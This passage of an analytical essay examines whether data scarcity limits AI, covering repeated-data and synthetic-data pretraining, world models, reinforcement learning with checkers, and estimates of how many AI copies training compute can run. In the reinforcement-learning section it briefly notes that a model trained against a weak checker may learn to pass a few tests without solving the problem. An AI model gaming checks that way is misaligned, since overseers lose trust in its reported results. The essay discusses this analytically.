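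Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*, training models on just 100 million tokens. In each training run they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and saved a copy of the model each time it settled. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. They combined the copies, giving more weight to those that corrected the others' mistakes. With 960 passes through the text in total, the combination matched the loss of a standard baseline trained on about 12.9 times as much data. By average accuracy on three ability tests, the data saving was about 16-fold.

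Time may become a tighter limit than computation. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that repeated training works best when the model processes a small batch of text before each adjustment to its weights. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, choosing a smaller batch raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20. Dividing the text differently on each pass, along with changes to how the model represents words, raised it to 32. But smaller batches mean more adjustments, which must happen one after another. Min extrapolated that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of text would benefit from about 214 passes, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. Spreading each copy of the model over more chips might make training up to 3.75 times faster, but even then it would take about six years. Min treats these numbers as illustrative, because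 the largest model in the experiments was nearly fifty times smaller.

Researchers disagree about whether the savings would persist in a leading model. Kim and colleagues found similar savings at every amount of text they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and predict that this will continue. Qin and colleagues found that repeated text helps less when a model is larger or already has plenty of text. Their fitted formula implies that repeating a corpus endlessly would be equivalent to having about five times as much fresh text for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but only about 1.6 times as much for a model with 70 billion parameters and the same ratio.

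Different methods may explain some of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues trained single models with large batches, which Min found made models overfit sooner, while Kim and colleagues used small batches and ensembles. Both groups used thousands of times less text than a leading model does. At a leading model's scale, the saving from repetition could be less than twofold or more than tenfold, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

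### Making new text from old

A developer can also vary the text instead of repeating it. Xu and colleagues trained models on the original text together with copies that had random words hidden, which helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports larger gains from rewriting. With 200 million tokens of real text and 32 rewritten versions of each document, a model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document increased this to 1.64 times. Adding passages that explained the reasoning behind the text worked best, at 1.80 times.

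Such results can overstate how much came from the original text, because a rewriting model trained on other data may add knowledge from that data. For example, Qin and colleagues paraphrased their documents with a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters. Even with this help, they estimate by extrapolation that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, mostly avoids this problem. It first searches a collection for pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as two articles about the same historical event. A model then learns to write one document of each pair when given the other. That model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the developers mix them into the training text. The new documents aren't just paraphrases, because the model has to infer what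 a document is about and then express it differently. The model's knowledge comes from the same collection, although a separate model matches the pairs.

The method uses pairs of documents because ordinary pretraining treats each document as unrelated to the others. A model learns how the words within an article fit together, but it isn't directly trained to recognize when two articles describe the same thing. Training on pairs helps it learn connections that were already in the data.

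Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion training tokens. The models answered questions better than models trained on repeated text. They achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much original text. Each further addition of text helps less than the last, so getting 60 percent of the improvement would take less than 60 percent of the extra text. If every doubling helped equally, it would take about six times as much text as the models had.

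Yang's results are more encouraging than the paraphrasing experiments and come from much larger models. But rewriting can't supply facts that the original text neither states nor implies. For example, a model can't work out a company's unwritten procedures by rephrasing its public reports.

### Practising in a learned simulation

For tasks that involve acting, a system can learn a world model, which predicts what the system's actions will do, and then practise on those predictions. The system learns this model from real experience of how the environment behaves. The developer can then use computing power to generate as much imagined practice as the budget allows.

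Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to play the building game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It first trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, learning to predict the next images on the screen. It then practised in its own simulation, using notes in the recordings about events such as collecting an item to learn which outcomes to aim for. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of actions in the right order, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it after learning only from recordings. It did substantially better than earlier systems that had used a hundred times as much data.

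The recordings also included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. When the researchers removed these from all but 100 of the 2,500 hours, the world model still learned most of what it had learned before about the effects of actions. This is promising for robotics, since there is much more video of people doing things than records of their exact movements. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, so the example is better evidence that AI systems are becoming more data-efficient than that they match people.

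EfficientZero V2 comes closer to matching human performance with the same amount of play. Wang and colleagues published it in 2024 and tested it on 26 Atari games with a limit of 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. The system learns a compact model of the game without predicting every pixel. Before acting, it samples several possible actions, predicts what would follow from each and devotes more computation to the promising ones. It also uses its improved model to learn more from old experience.

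EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. Its scores differed greatly between games, as these approximate figures show.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
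| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

In nine games, including the last three in the table, people beat every deep RL system that Wang and colleagues compared. EfficientZero V2 tends to win games that often reward quick reactions, while people tend to win games that require exploring a large area, waiting for the right moment or carrying out a long plan before any reward arrives. Imagined practice helps little in such games at first, because a system can't rehearse the route to a reward it has never found. A person who sees a detective and a row of buildings in Private Eye already has some idea of what to try.

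Whether these systems really learn from less data depends on whether imagined practice counts as data. AlphaZero, for example, used almost no outside data but needed 44 million games against itself. Those games clearly matter when judging whether machines learn the way people do. But the reassurance argument is about whether a shortage of data will stop AI systems from becoming dangerous, so here we should count only the data that developers have to collect from the world.

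Most successes with world models have come in games and other limited settings. Waymo and Tesla also train their driving systems in learned simulations, but still collect enormous amounts of real driving data. Nobody has yet shown a world model broad enough to train a language model on the full range of tasks people give it.

### Reinforcement learning as a source of data

Language models don't always need a learned simulation, because some tasks can be run on a computer with little computation. For example, a program can test another program thousands of times an hour. Patel describes reinforcement learning on such tasks as a way of generating synthetic data. The company uses computation to produce attempts and a checker to find the good ones, and the model learns from those much as it learned from internet text.

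The checker is essential because it adds information that the model didn't have. Without one, the new data would contain the model's mistakes at the same rate as before, so training on that data wouldn't make the mistakes less likely. The quality of the checker also limits what the model learns. If the checker tests only whether a program passes a few tests, the model may learn to pass those tests without solving the problem.

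Computation can make up for a low success rate, but not for one that is practically zero, because a checker can only select among the attempts that the model makes. If the model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of including a success, and about 300 raise that chance to 95 percent. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, reaching 95 percent takes about 3 million.

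The worked examples that companies buy from experts can raise a model's success rate on a task from almost zero to one in a hundred, and RL can then produce much of the remaining improvement. Developers can also start with easier versions of the task, since training on these may improve the model enough that it sometimes succeeds at the harder ones. The need for some initial success therefore limits which tasks RL can start with more than it limits how skilled the model can eventually become.

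Training also needs many rollouts because one success usually isn't enough. GRPO, the common method that Patel mentions, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored better than average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none scores better than average, so there is nothing to reinforce. Even a mixed result doesn't show which step made the difference. A successful attempt may include useless steps that training also reinforces, and it takes many attempts for such accidents to average out.

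Newman's estimate of roughly one bit of information per attempt is the maximum for a pass-or-fail result, reached only when the model succeeds half the time. When the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average result carries only about 0.08 bits, because failure was already expected. RL is therefore least efficient on the tasks where the model has the most to learn.

RL can still produce very strong skills when each attempt takes little time and few resources. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and a perfect checker, because the rules of chess define both the legal moves and the winner. Mathematics and programming come fairly close to these conditions. A week-long chemistry experiment does not come close, and a developer who wants to run it a thousand times within a reasonable period needs either many laboratories or a good simulation.

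### The price of using less data

Most of these methods save data by using more computation. Xu's method processes each batch of text twice, an ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training, and EfficientZero V2 searches through the predicted outcomes of possible actions before it acts. Some researchers conclude that developers will soon run out of easy improvements and will then need more computation for any further gain in sample efficiency.

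The results of Mandal and colleagues show that a large increase in computing power can save little additional data. Going from 256 to 960 passes increased their data saving only from about 12 times to 12.9 times. At that rate, a year's fourfold growth in computing power would be worth only about 8 percent more data. But their method needed only about 56 passes to match the earlier ensemble's result at 256, so better methods can also reduce the computing power needed.

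A few improvements take almost no extra computation. Dividing the text differently on each pass, as Min did, takes none, and neither does stronger weight decay once a developer has found the right setting. More surprisingly, Lee and colleagues reported in 2026 that a short period of training on abstract, computer-generated patterns helped models learn language from less text and with less computation. But according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, earlier work of this kind had not explicitly compared results at equal computation both when text is scarce and when it is plentiful, so Lee's result alone doesn't show that the gain would hold in both cases.

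The evidence therefore supports the claim fairly well for improvements to current methods, but much less well for methods that nobody has invented yet. Patel suspects that people are on a different scaling curve, and Byrnes expects that a much more efficient way of learning exists. Experiments on variations of today's algorithms can't rule out either possibility. Whether AI might find such an algorithm is a separate question.

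If replacing data still takes more computation, premise 2 is weakest for tasks where results are easy to check or can be simulated accurately. For these tasks, inefficient learning is mainly an expense, and a company that pays it once can run many copies of the trained model. For tasks where developers have only a fixed collection of text, experiments have so far mostly reduced the data needed by a factor of 1.3 to 17.5, at a much smaller scale than a leading model. Whether that is enough depends on how much relevant data exists.

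## What copying, parallel work and speed make up for

Developers can use computing power to reduce the amount of data a model needs. Even without reducing it, they can gather the data faster or get more use out of what the model has learned. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a company can copy it to as many computers as it can afford. A person who has mastered a trade can practise it in only one place at a time and may take years to teach it to someone else.

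Machines have four advantages over people. One training run serves every copy, so each copy doesn't have to be trained separately. The copies can work in parallel. Each can work faster than a person, and at all hours. Developers can also pool what separate copies experience, so that one model learns from all of it. A company can have some of these advantages without the others. For example, the copies of a chatbot talk to millions of people at once, but none learns from the others' conversations unless the developer later trains on the records.

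The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which helps show what copying, parallel work and speed can and can't do. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, a speed superintelligence could do what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that they can split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, and need not be faster.

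Running a model faster adds speed, and running more copies adds collective ability, but neither directly improves the quality of a single copy's thinking. If learning from few examples is part of that quality, a million copies of a model that needs many examples will each still need many. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, which requires performance far beyond any current system "across many very general domains". A million copies that all lack the same skill might not meet that standard.

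But the line between speed and quality isn't sharp. Someone who can't follow a proof in an hour may follow it after a month of study. The reassurance argument works only if there are dangerous abilities that a slow learner can't reach this way, however many copies it has and however fast they run.

### Sharing the cost of learning

Patel observes that AI companies can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. The experience needed for training can be spread in the same way, because a model learns a skill once and is then copied, while each person has to learn it separately. If a machine needs *k* times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, and *m* copies then use the skill, the experience needed per working copy is *k*/*m* times what each person needs. If *k* is 1,000 and *m* is 10,000, that is a tenth of a person's training per copy.

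Copying can also make up for the cost of extra practice. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that GPT-5 could do a programming task for $1 to $10 that would take a person an hour and cost $50 to $100 in wages. At those rates, 2,000 hours of practice would cost $100,000 to $200,000 for a person. A machine that needed a thousand times as much practice would cost $2 million to $20 million to train, which is 10 to 200 times as much. It would pay for itself once it did the work of 10 to 200 trained people. The real cost would be higher, because someone has to write the tasks, check the results and update the model.

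### How many copies a training run pays for

Training a data-hungry model takes a lot of computing power, and the owner can then use the same chips to run it. This makes it possible to estimate how many copies the owner could run soon after training.

A model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations to produce a token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. If the developer spent the same computation on running the model, it would produce

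6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

The size of the model cancels out, so the answer depends only on how much data the model needed. With 40 trillion training tokens, the same computation could produce 120 trillion new ones. A worker who thinks at 10 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year produces 72 million tokens, so the training computation is enough for about 1.7 million worker-years. If training took three months, the same chips could do the work of nearly 7 million people over the next three months.

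A model that learned from only 200 million tokens, about as many words as a person takes in before adulthood, would take so little computation to train that the same amount could run it for only about eight worker-years. Training on more data takes more computation, which can then be used to run more copies. A developer with the same chips and a more data-efficient model could run just as many, so inefficiency isn't an advantage. But a system that needed a lot of data to reach human-level skills would be unlikely to arrive as a single machine, because anyone with enough chips to train it could also run a workforce of copies.

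The calculation leaves out several things:

- A model may need more or fewer tokens than a person to do the same work. Ten a second is close to the speed of human thought that Denain and colleagues use, 380 words a minute.
- Generating text often uses chips less efficiently than training does. Epoch AI assumes that running a model uses 5 to 30 percent of a chip's theoretical capacity. If training uses 40 percent, the 1.7 million worker-years fall to between 0.2 million and 1.3 million.
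- Workers also have to read, and long documents take extra computation.
- Reinforcement learning adds to the computation used in training. Including it would raise the number of copies.

Holden Karnofsky reached a much higher number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI system that could do anything a person working remotely could do, and assumed that it would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. He compared that number of copies to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

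Karnofsky's estimate comes to about 1.4 billion working years of 2,000 hours each, roughly 800 times the figure for a model trained on 40 trillion tokens. Almost all of the difference comes from how much training he assumed. At 10 tokens a second, the computation he assumed for running each copy corresponds to a model with 5 trillion parameters, and 10^30 operations would train such a model on about 33 quadrillion tokens. Nobody has that much text, so a developer would have to spend most of the computation on something else, such as RL. His estimate of several hundred million copies therefore applies to a system that learns far less efficiently than current ones.

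### The cost of long reasoning

Karnofsky also assumed that running a model would be cheap compared with training it. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, argues that this may not hold for models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 a task at its most expensive setting. If the first human-level systems cost that much to run, running hundreds of millions of copies becomes much less plausible.

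Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) works out the effect. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once, so the 1.7 million worker-years would fall to 17,000. Human-level AI might cost more than human workers at first, which would give safety researchers time to study it before it had large effects on society.

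This objection is probably strongest in the first months after a new ability appears. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggested that the first AI able to replace a research engineer might need $10 million to $20 million of computing a year. He expected the cost to fall quickly, partly through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. He also pointed out that the most expensive reasoning had improved results only a little. On ARC's puzzles, spending more than $1,000 a task instead of about $3 to $10 had raised the score from about 75 percent to 85 percent. A company that accepted the lower score could have run at least a hundred times as many copies for the same money.

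### Estimates of current AI workforces

Another approach is to start from the chips that companies already have. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do programming that takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, they settled on 7 million.

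01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) makes three worldwide estimates, based on revenue, chips and electricity. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projects what one leading company could run at the end of 2027.

| Source | Hardware counted | Number of AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI, late 2025 | 7 million (90 percent interval: 400,000 to about 300 million) |
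| 01.me | Whole world, early 2026 | 6.8 million by chips, 8 million by revenue, 15.4 million by electricity |
| Dean | 6 percent of a leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | 1 million, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person |

By these estimates, OpenAI alone had about as many AI workers as the whole world did a few months later, which is odd. The estimates differ mainly in how much hardware they assign to each worker. 01.me assumes about 650 watts per worker, close to the power that one Nvidia H100 chip draws. Epoch AI's figures imply about 15 workers per chip. A third method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers. The size of the AI workforce is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten, and perhaps by more than a factor of a hundred.

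The hardware has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI had a tenth of it or slightly more at the end of 2025. That suggests OpenAI had the equivalent of perhaps 2 million H100s, nearly twice what Denain and colleagues assumed.

All of these figures apply only to tasks that AI can do. Seven million copies of GPT-5 could not take over the jobs of seven million people, because each copy would fail at the same parts of the job. A large workforce makes up for the large amount of data AI needs to learn a skill, but it makes up for a missing skill only if the copies can help AI learn it.

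### How fast each copy works

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that the gap in speed between chips and neurons doesn't show that AI thinks millions of times faster than humans. A chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, while a neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times, but producing one token takes a long series of steps, each with an enormous number of operations.

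Greenblatt made a more careful estimate in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagined an AI company around 2029 or 2030 with enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human workers. He cut this to a million, to allow for the long reasoning needed to match the very best human researchers. He then asked how much faster the copies could work if there were fewer of them, and multiplied four factors:

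| Source of speed | Factor |
|---|---|
| Producing text faster than people think | 5 |
| Working at all hours | 3 |
| Handing easier parts of a task to a weaker, faster model | 2 |
| Coordinating better than people | 2 |
| Total | 60 |

He rounded the total down to 50, which left 20,000 copies, each as good as a top researcher and 50 times as fast. The factor for coordination comes from copying. A model that has spent hours understanding a problem can split into several copies that all start with that understanding, whereas a human team has to brief each new member.

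The factor of three for working hours is the most certain, since computers don't sleep. Greenblatt offered the two factors of two as rough guesses. The factor of five depends on how much a model has to reason. He put the usual speed of text generation at about 100 tokens a second. At that speed, the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 needed for programming that takes a person an hour would take between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours, so it could be almost four times as fast as a person or take almost three times as long. Reading is much faster, because a model can process a whole document in parallel. Greenblatt thought a model could in principle read a million tokens in a minute or less.

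Faster chips could change this. Dean expects each copy to produce 500 words a second on specialised hardware by the end of 2027, which he counts as 50 times the speed of human thought. But the number of copies is at least as uncertain as their speed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, another 2025 piece, by Greenblatt and Lifland, assumes the same 50-fold speed but 200,000 copies instead of 20,000.

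### Pooling experience

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has stressed how easily digital minds can share what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he contrasts them with systems like the brain, where knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. A teacher can pass on some of this knowledge by getting a student to imitate what the teacher says and does, but this is slow. Digital copies of the same model can each train on different data and then average what they have learned.

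In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton explained how copies of a model share what they learn. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb the data it has seen, and then all the copies change their weights by the average of those amounts. If the model has a trillion connections, they exchange something like a trillion bits. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton concludes that digital minds are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

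The 200 million words a person hears while growing up contain roughly a billion bits, at about one bit per letter of English. A single exchange between copies could carry a thousand times as many. But the copies learn far less from each other than this suggests, because many of the changes repeat the same lesson and others reflect accidents of the data that one copy happened to see.

Averaging works because the copies start out identical, so a given weight does the same job in each of them. The synapses of two people don't correspond in this way. Developers already use averaging in large training runs, where groups of chips process different examples and average their weight adjustments before applying them. If copies learn separately for a long time, their weights become increasingly different, and averaging can damage what each has learned.

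Copies already at work mostly have fixed weights, so companies pool their experience more slowly, by training the next version on records of what the copies did. Denain and colleagues note that if millions of copies learned from their work and shared the results, AI could pick up missing skills very quickly. That would require better continual learning than current systems have.

### How long a slow learner takes

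Pooling doesn't make a model more sample-efficient. The copies together still need as much experience as one copy would, but they can get it much sooner. Suppose a skill takes a person *h* hours to learn, and a machine needs *k* times as much practice. If *n* instances practise at *s* times human speed and pool everything perfectly, the time they need is

*T* = *kh* / *ns*.

A person might learn a skill in 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. A machine that needs a thousand times as much practice would need 2 million hours. In this example, the machine practises at human speed but never stops.

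| Learner | Practice per learner (hours) | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 40 hours a week | 2,000 | 50 weeks |
| One machine instance | 2,000,000 | 228 years |
| 228 instances, pooled | about 8,800 | 1 year |
| 10,000 instances, pooled | 200 | 8 days |

With 228 instances, the machine learns about as quickly as the person, even though it needs a thousand times as much practice. With 10,000, it learns about 40 times faster. If the practice could also run at 50 times human speed, as it might in a simulation, 10,000 instances would need four hours.

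A thousandfold inefficiency can therefore be minor or insurmountable, depending on whether many instances can practise at once. Any company with a few thousand chips can run 10,000 instances on programming exercises. It is much harder to find 10,000 patients with a rare disease, and there is only one version of any particular company's internal politics. An AI that must learn from a situation that exists only once can't divide the practice among copies, so it would need those 228 years.

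### Where more copies stop helping

Adding copies doesn't speed up steps that each depend on the one before. If such steps make up a tenth of a project, many copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one copy. Running each copy faster still helps, but only with thinking or computing. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person can't make a cell culture grow faster or get a customer to reply sooner.

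Slow feedback is a particular problem for learning. Suppose a skill takes 20 rounds of practice, each building on the lessons of the last, and the results of each round take six months to arrive. Learning the skill will take ten years, whether there are ten instances or ten million. More instances make the lessons from each round more reliable and may reduce the number of rounds needed, but they don't shorten the wait for each round's results. With programming exercises, the results arrive almost immediately.

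AI researchers may also have to wait for computing power. In the LessWrong discussion *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, some commenters argue that progress depends on large experiments, since ideas that work in small models often fail in big ones. If so, a company that added many researchers without adding chips might mainly lengthen its queue for experiments.

Workers also tend to contribute less each as their number grows. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that nine software engineers can't do in one month what would take one engineer nine months. In their thought experiment about AI companies, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers, and to the power of only 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. On these assumptions, the first increase, which is fivefold, and the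 second, which is fiftyfold, would each raise output only about threefold.

These exponents are guesses about research, but applying them to the learning example shows how much it depends on perfect pooling. With an exponent of 0.7, 10,000 instances would learn only as fast as 631 perfectly pooled ones, and the skill would take 132 days to learn instead of 8. With an exponent of 0.3, they would learn only as fast as 16, and the skill would take 14 years. Practice is probably easier to divide among instances than research, because one instance's attempt at an exercise doesn't interfere with another's. But a model improves through a series of updates, and past a certain point, adding more attempts to each update helps less and less.

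Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* copies each estimate some quantity and then average their answers. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimators. With a correlation of just 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten independent ones. Greenblatt mentions that sampling 64 answers from a model and taking the most common one brings only a modest improvement, which is what we would expect if the errors are similar. The problem could be worse in research, where a group that shares the same blind spots may never consider the best idea. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that AI researchers might individually match the best people and still do worse as a group because they think too much alike. Their estimate assumes that someone has solved this problem.

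For all these reasons, the rate of progress rises much less than the amount of labour. In 2025, Greenblatt's economic model implied that his 20,000 fast researchers would at first improve AI algorithms about 50 times as quickly as people do now, but he thought this was probably too high and lowered it to about 20. In 2026, he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* that he expected four or five years of AI progress in the year after AI matched the top human experts in the field. The 2026 figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers a whole year and all sources of progress. But in both cases he expected much less than a 50-fold gain from a workforce larger than today's and 50 times as fast.

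Copying, speed and pooling best offset slow learning when a skill is useful in many places, many instances can practise it at once, and results arrive quickly. They help least with knowledge that is specific to one situation. Ten thousand copies, each working in a different office, could quickly learn what offices have in common, but each would still have to learn for itself which colleagues to trust and why the last reorganisation failed. How much new experience it needs to learn these things would matter as much as it does for a person.

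## Whether missing data sets a ceiling on what AI can do

Copying and speed don't help much with a task that AI systems can't practise. Some tasks are rare or new, and others give results only after years. If nobody can simulate such a task, a developer can't use computing power to make up for the missing practice. Premise 2 of the reassurance argument is most likely to be true for these tasks.

People who say that AI lacks the data for a task may mean quite different things:

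- AI systems of the current kind will never do the task well in practice, so there is a capability ceiling.
- AI systems will learn to do it, but only after someone has spent years gathering the data.
- AI systems are uneven, so at any given time they do this task much worse than others for which data are plentiful.

Premise 2 requires that missing data set a ceiling on what AI can do. If missing data only delays progress, people just get more time to prepare. If it leaves AI strong in some areas and weak in others, that is reassuring only if a catastrophe would require the abilities AI lacks.

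### How missing data delays or prevents learning

Suppose a system needs *n* examples to learn a skill. Its developer already has *S* of them and can collect *r* more each year. The time until the system can learn the skill is

*T* = (*n* − *S*) / *r* years.

A rare disease might have 100 new cases a year and no usable old records, and a doctor might learn to recognise it from 20 cases. An AI system that needs ten times as many cases would have enough after two years, but one that needs a thousand times as many would have to wait 200 years. If hospitals refused to share their records, neither system could learn from cases at all.

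The developer could also wait forever if the task keeps changing. If examples stop being useful after *c* years, the developer never has more than *r* × *c* useful ones. For example, if the disease changes so much that cases are no help after five years, there are never more than 500 useful cases. That is enough for a system that needs 200 but not for one that needs 20,000. This is a real ceiling on capability, although it would rise if the developer collected data faster or built a system that learned from less.

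Having too few examples of a skill is different from having none. In a post on data bottlenecks, Forethought uses the term "data coverage" for whether the training data include any examples of a skill. For example, a company may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of the steps people took to build them. More such spreadsheets would increase the quantity of data but not its coverage.

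### Reed's argument from practice

Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) makes the fullest argument about data coverage. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues against the idea that AI systems could become superintelligent at everything while shut inside a data centre.

He begins by claiming that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI systems seem to him to learn the particular skills they have practised, and he sees little sign of a single general intelligence behind them. He says few people in 2016 would have predicted a system that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, which says that each environment takes an engineer about a week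 to build and corrects one observed failure in a leading model. If RL taught broad abilities, he would expect AI companies to have demonstrated this by now.

Reed's next premise is that the data needed to practise most tasks do not exist. The internet is full of descriptions of tasks and advice about them, but has few records of people doing them. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A chatbot can write good advice about the card game Dominion, he says, without being much good at playing it. Programming is an exception because the text programmers write is the work itself. For other tasks, better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a learner that needs a thousand times less data needs some data.

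Finally, Reed argues that simulation can't supply the missing data, because a system that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulated practice is making it better. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that markets reveal what people want through their choices. Some information about a product therefore doesn't exist until someone tries to sell it, so no simulator can include it beforehand.

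Reed concludes that AI will acquire most skills only by working in the real economy, which will be slow and expensive. He is therefore arguing that missing data will delay AI. In terms of the formula, *r* is close to zero inside a data centre and rises as companies deploy AI.

The argument that AI lacks training data is persuasive for tasks that people do in private or with their hands, but it is usually an exaggeration to say that there is no data. Forethought suggests that for each job, a thousand people could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. In four months, they would produce about 300 years of recorded experience. If a person takes a year to learn the job, and watching is as good as doing, that would be enough for a system that needs 300 times as much experience as a person. A system that needs a thousand times as much would require about a year of recording.

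Companies may refuse to share such recordings. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects this to change, because an AI company could pay more for the data than the customer expects to earn from keeping it private. The two could also agree that a system trained on the data would work only for that customer. But such a deal would slow learning, because the AI company couldn't pool data from different firms.

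Hayek's point applies to people too. A restaurant owner doesn't know what customers want before opening, and many restaurants fail. The missing information makes the task hard for everyone, but doesn't keep AI below human level. How AI compares with people depends on how many real attempts each needs. A learner that needs a thousand openings to learn what an owner learns from two would be at a severe disadvantage.

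### Keeping up with change

Yarrow Bouchard makes a stronger claim than Reed, that the present kind of AI system will not reach human-level general intelligence however large it becomes. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* uses the StarCraft program AlphaStar to illustrate the problem of a changing task. AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising at a certain point within the top league. Some leading players guessed that this was because the league had only about 200 players in each region, who met AlphaStar repeatedly and learned how to beat it. Bouchard thinks a short match favours the AI, while a hundred games spread over a month would favour the human.

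This is the case in which *n* is greater than *r* × *c*, and it is the best argument for a true ceiling. But it assumes that the system must relearn the whole task whenever something changes, and often only a small part changes. An accountant who knows the old tax code only needs to learn the amendments, and a language model that can read and apply them doesn't need thousands of new examples either. So whether a changing world sets a ceiling depends on how well models adapt to new material, both in their current input and over longer periods.

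Bouchard has other reasons for thinking that scaling will fail. One is the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that, for RL on language models, repeating the scale-up that companies had already done would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a good reason to doubt that companies can keep improving models just by scaling up the same kind of training, but a weaker reason to expect models to stop improving, because developers also change their methods. Bouchard also says that models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text. Dreamer 4 is a partial counterexample, because it learned to play Minecraft mostly from video that wasn't labeled with the players' actions.

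Bouchard also wrote in November 2025 that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, despite having been trained on most of what people have written.

### Learning on the job

In August 2026, Greenblatt debated these questions with Patel, who doubted that AI could master tasks such as running a chip factory or persuading Congress to pass a bill if it had no data about them. Greenblatt replied that an AI system could learn them on the job. Developers would train it in many different environments where it would have to work out what was going on, learn quickly from feedback and manage limited resources, and where some mistakes would leave it permanently worse off. A system that did well across them would have learned how to adapt. At the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, it would become a good engineer through something like a larger version of in-context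 learning, without having memorised how TSMC works.

Greenblatt expects varied training to reduce *n* for every later skill. He thinks this is already happening, and gives the example of a model making a complicated change to a program with a very large amount of code. In an hour, the model can understand the code about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks. After that it improves little, and it doesn't match someone who has worked on the code for two years. Older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, might have understood it only about as well as a person who had worked on it for a day.

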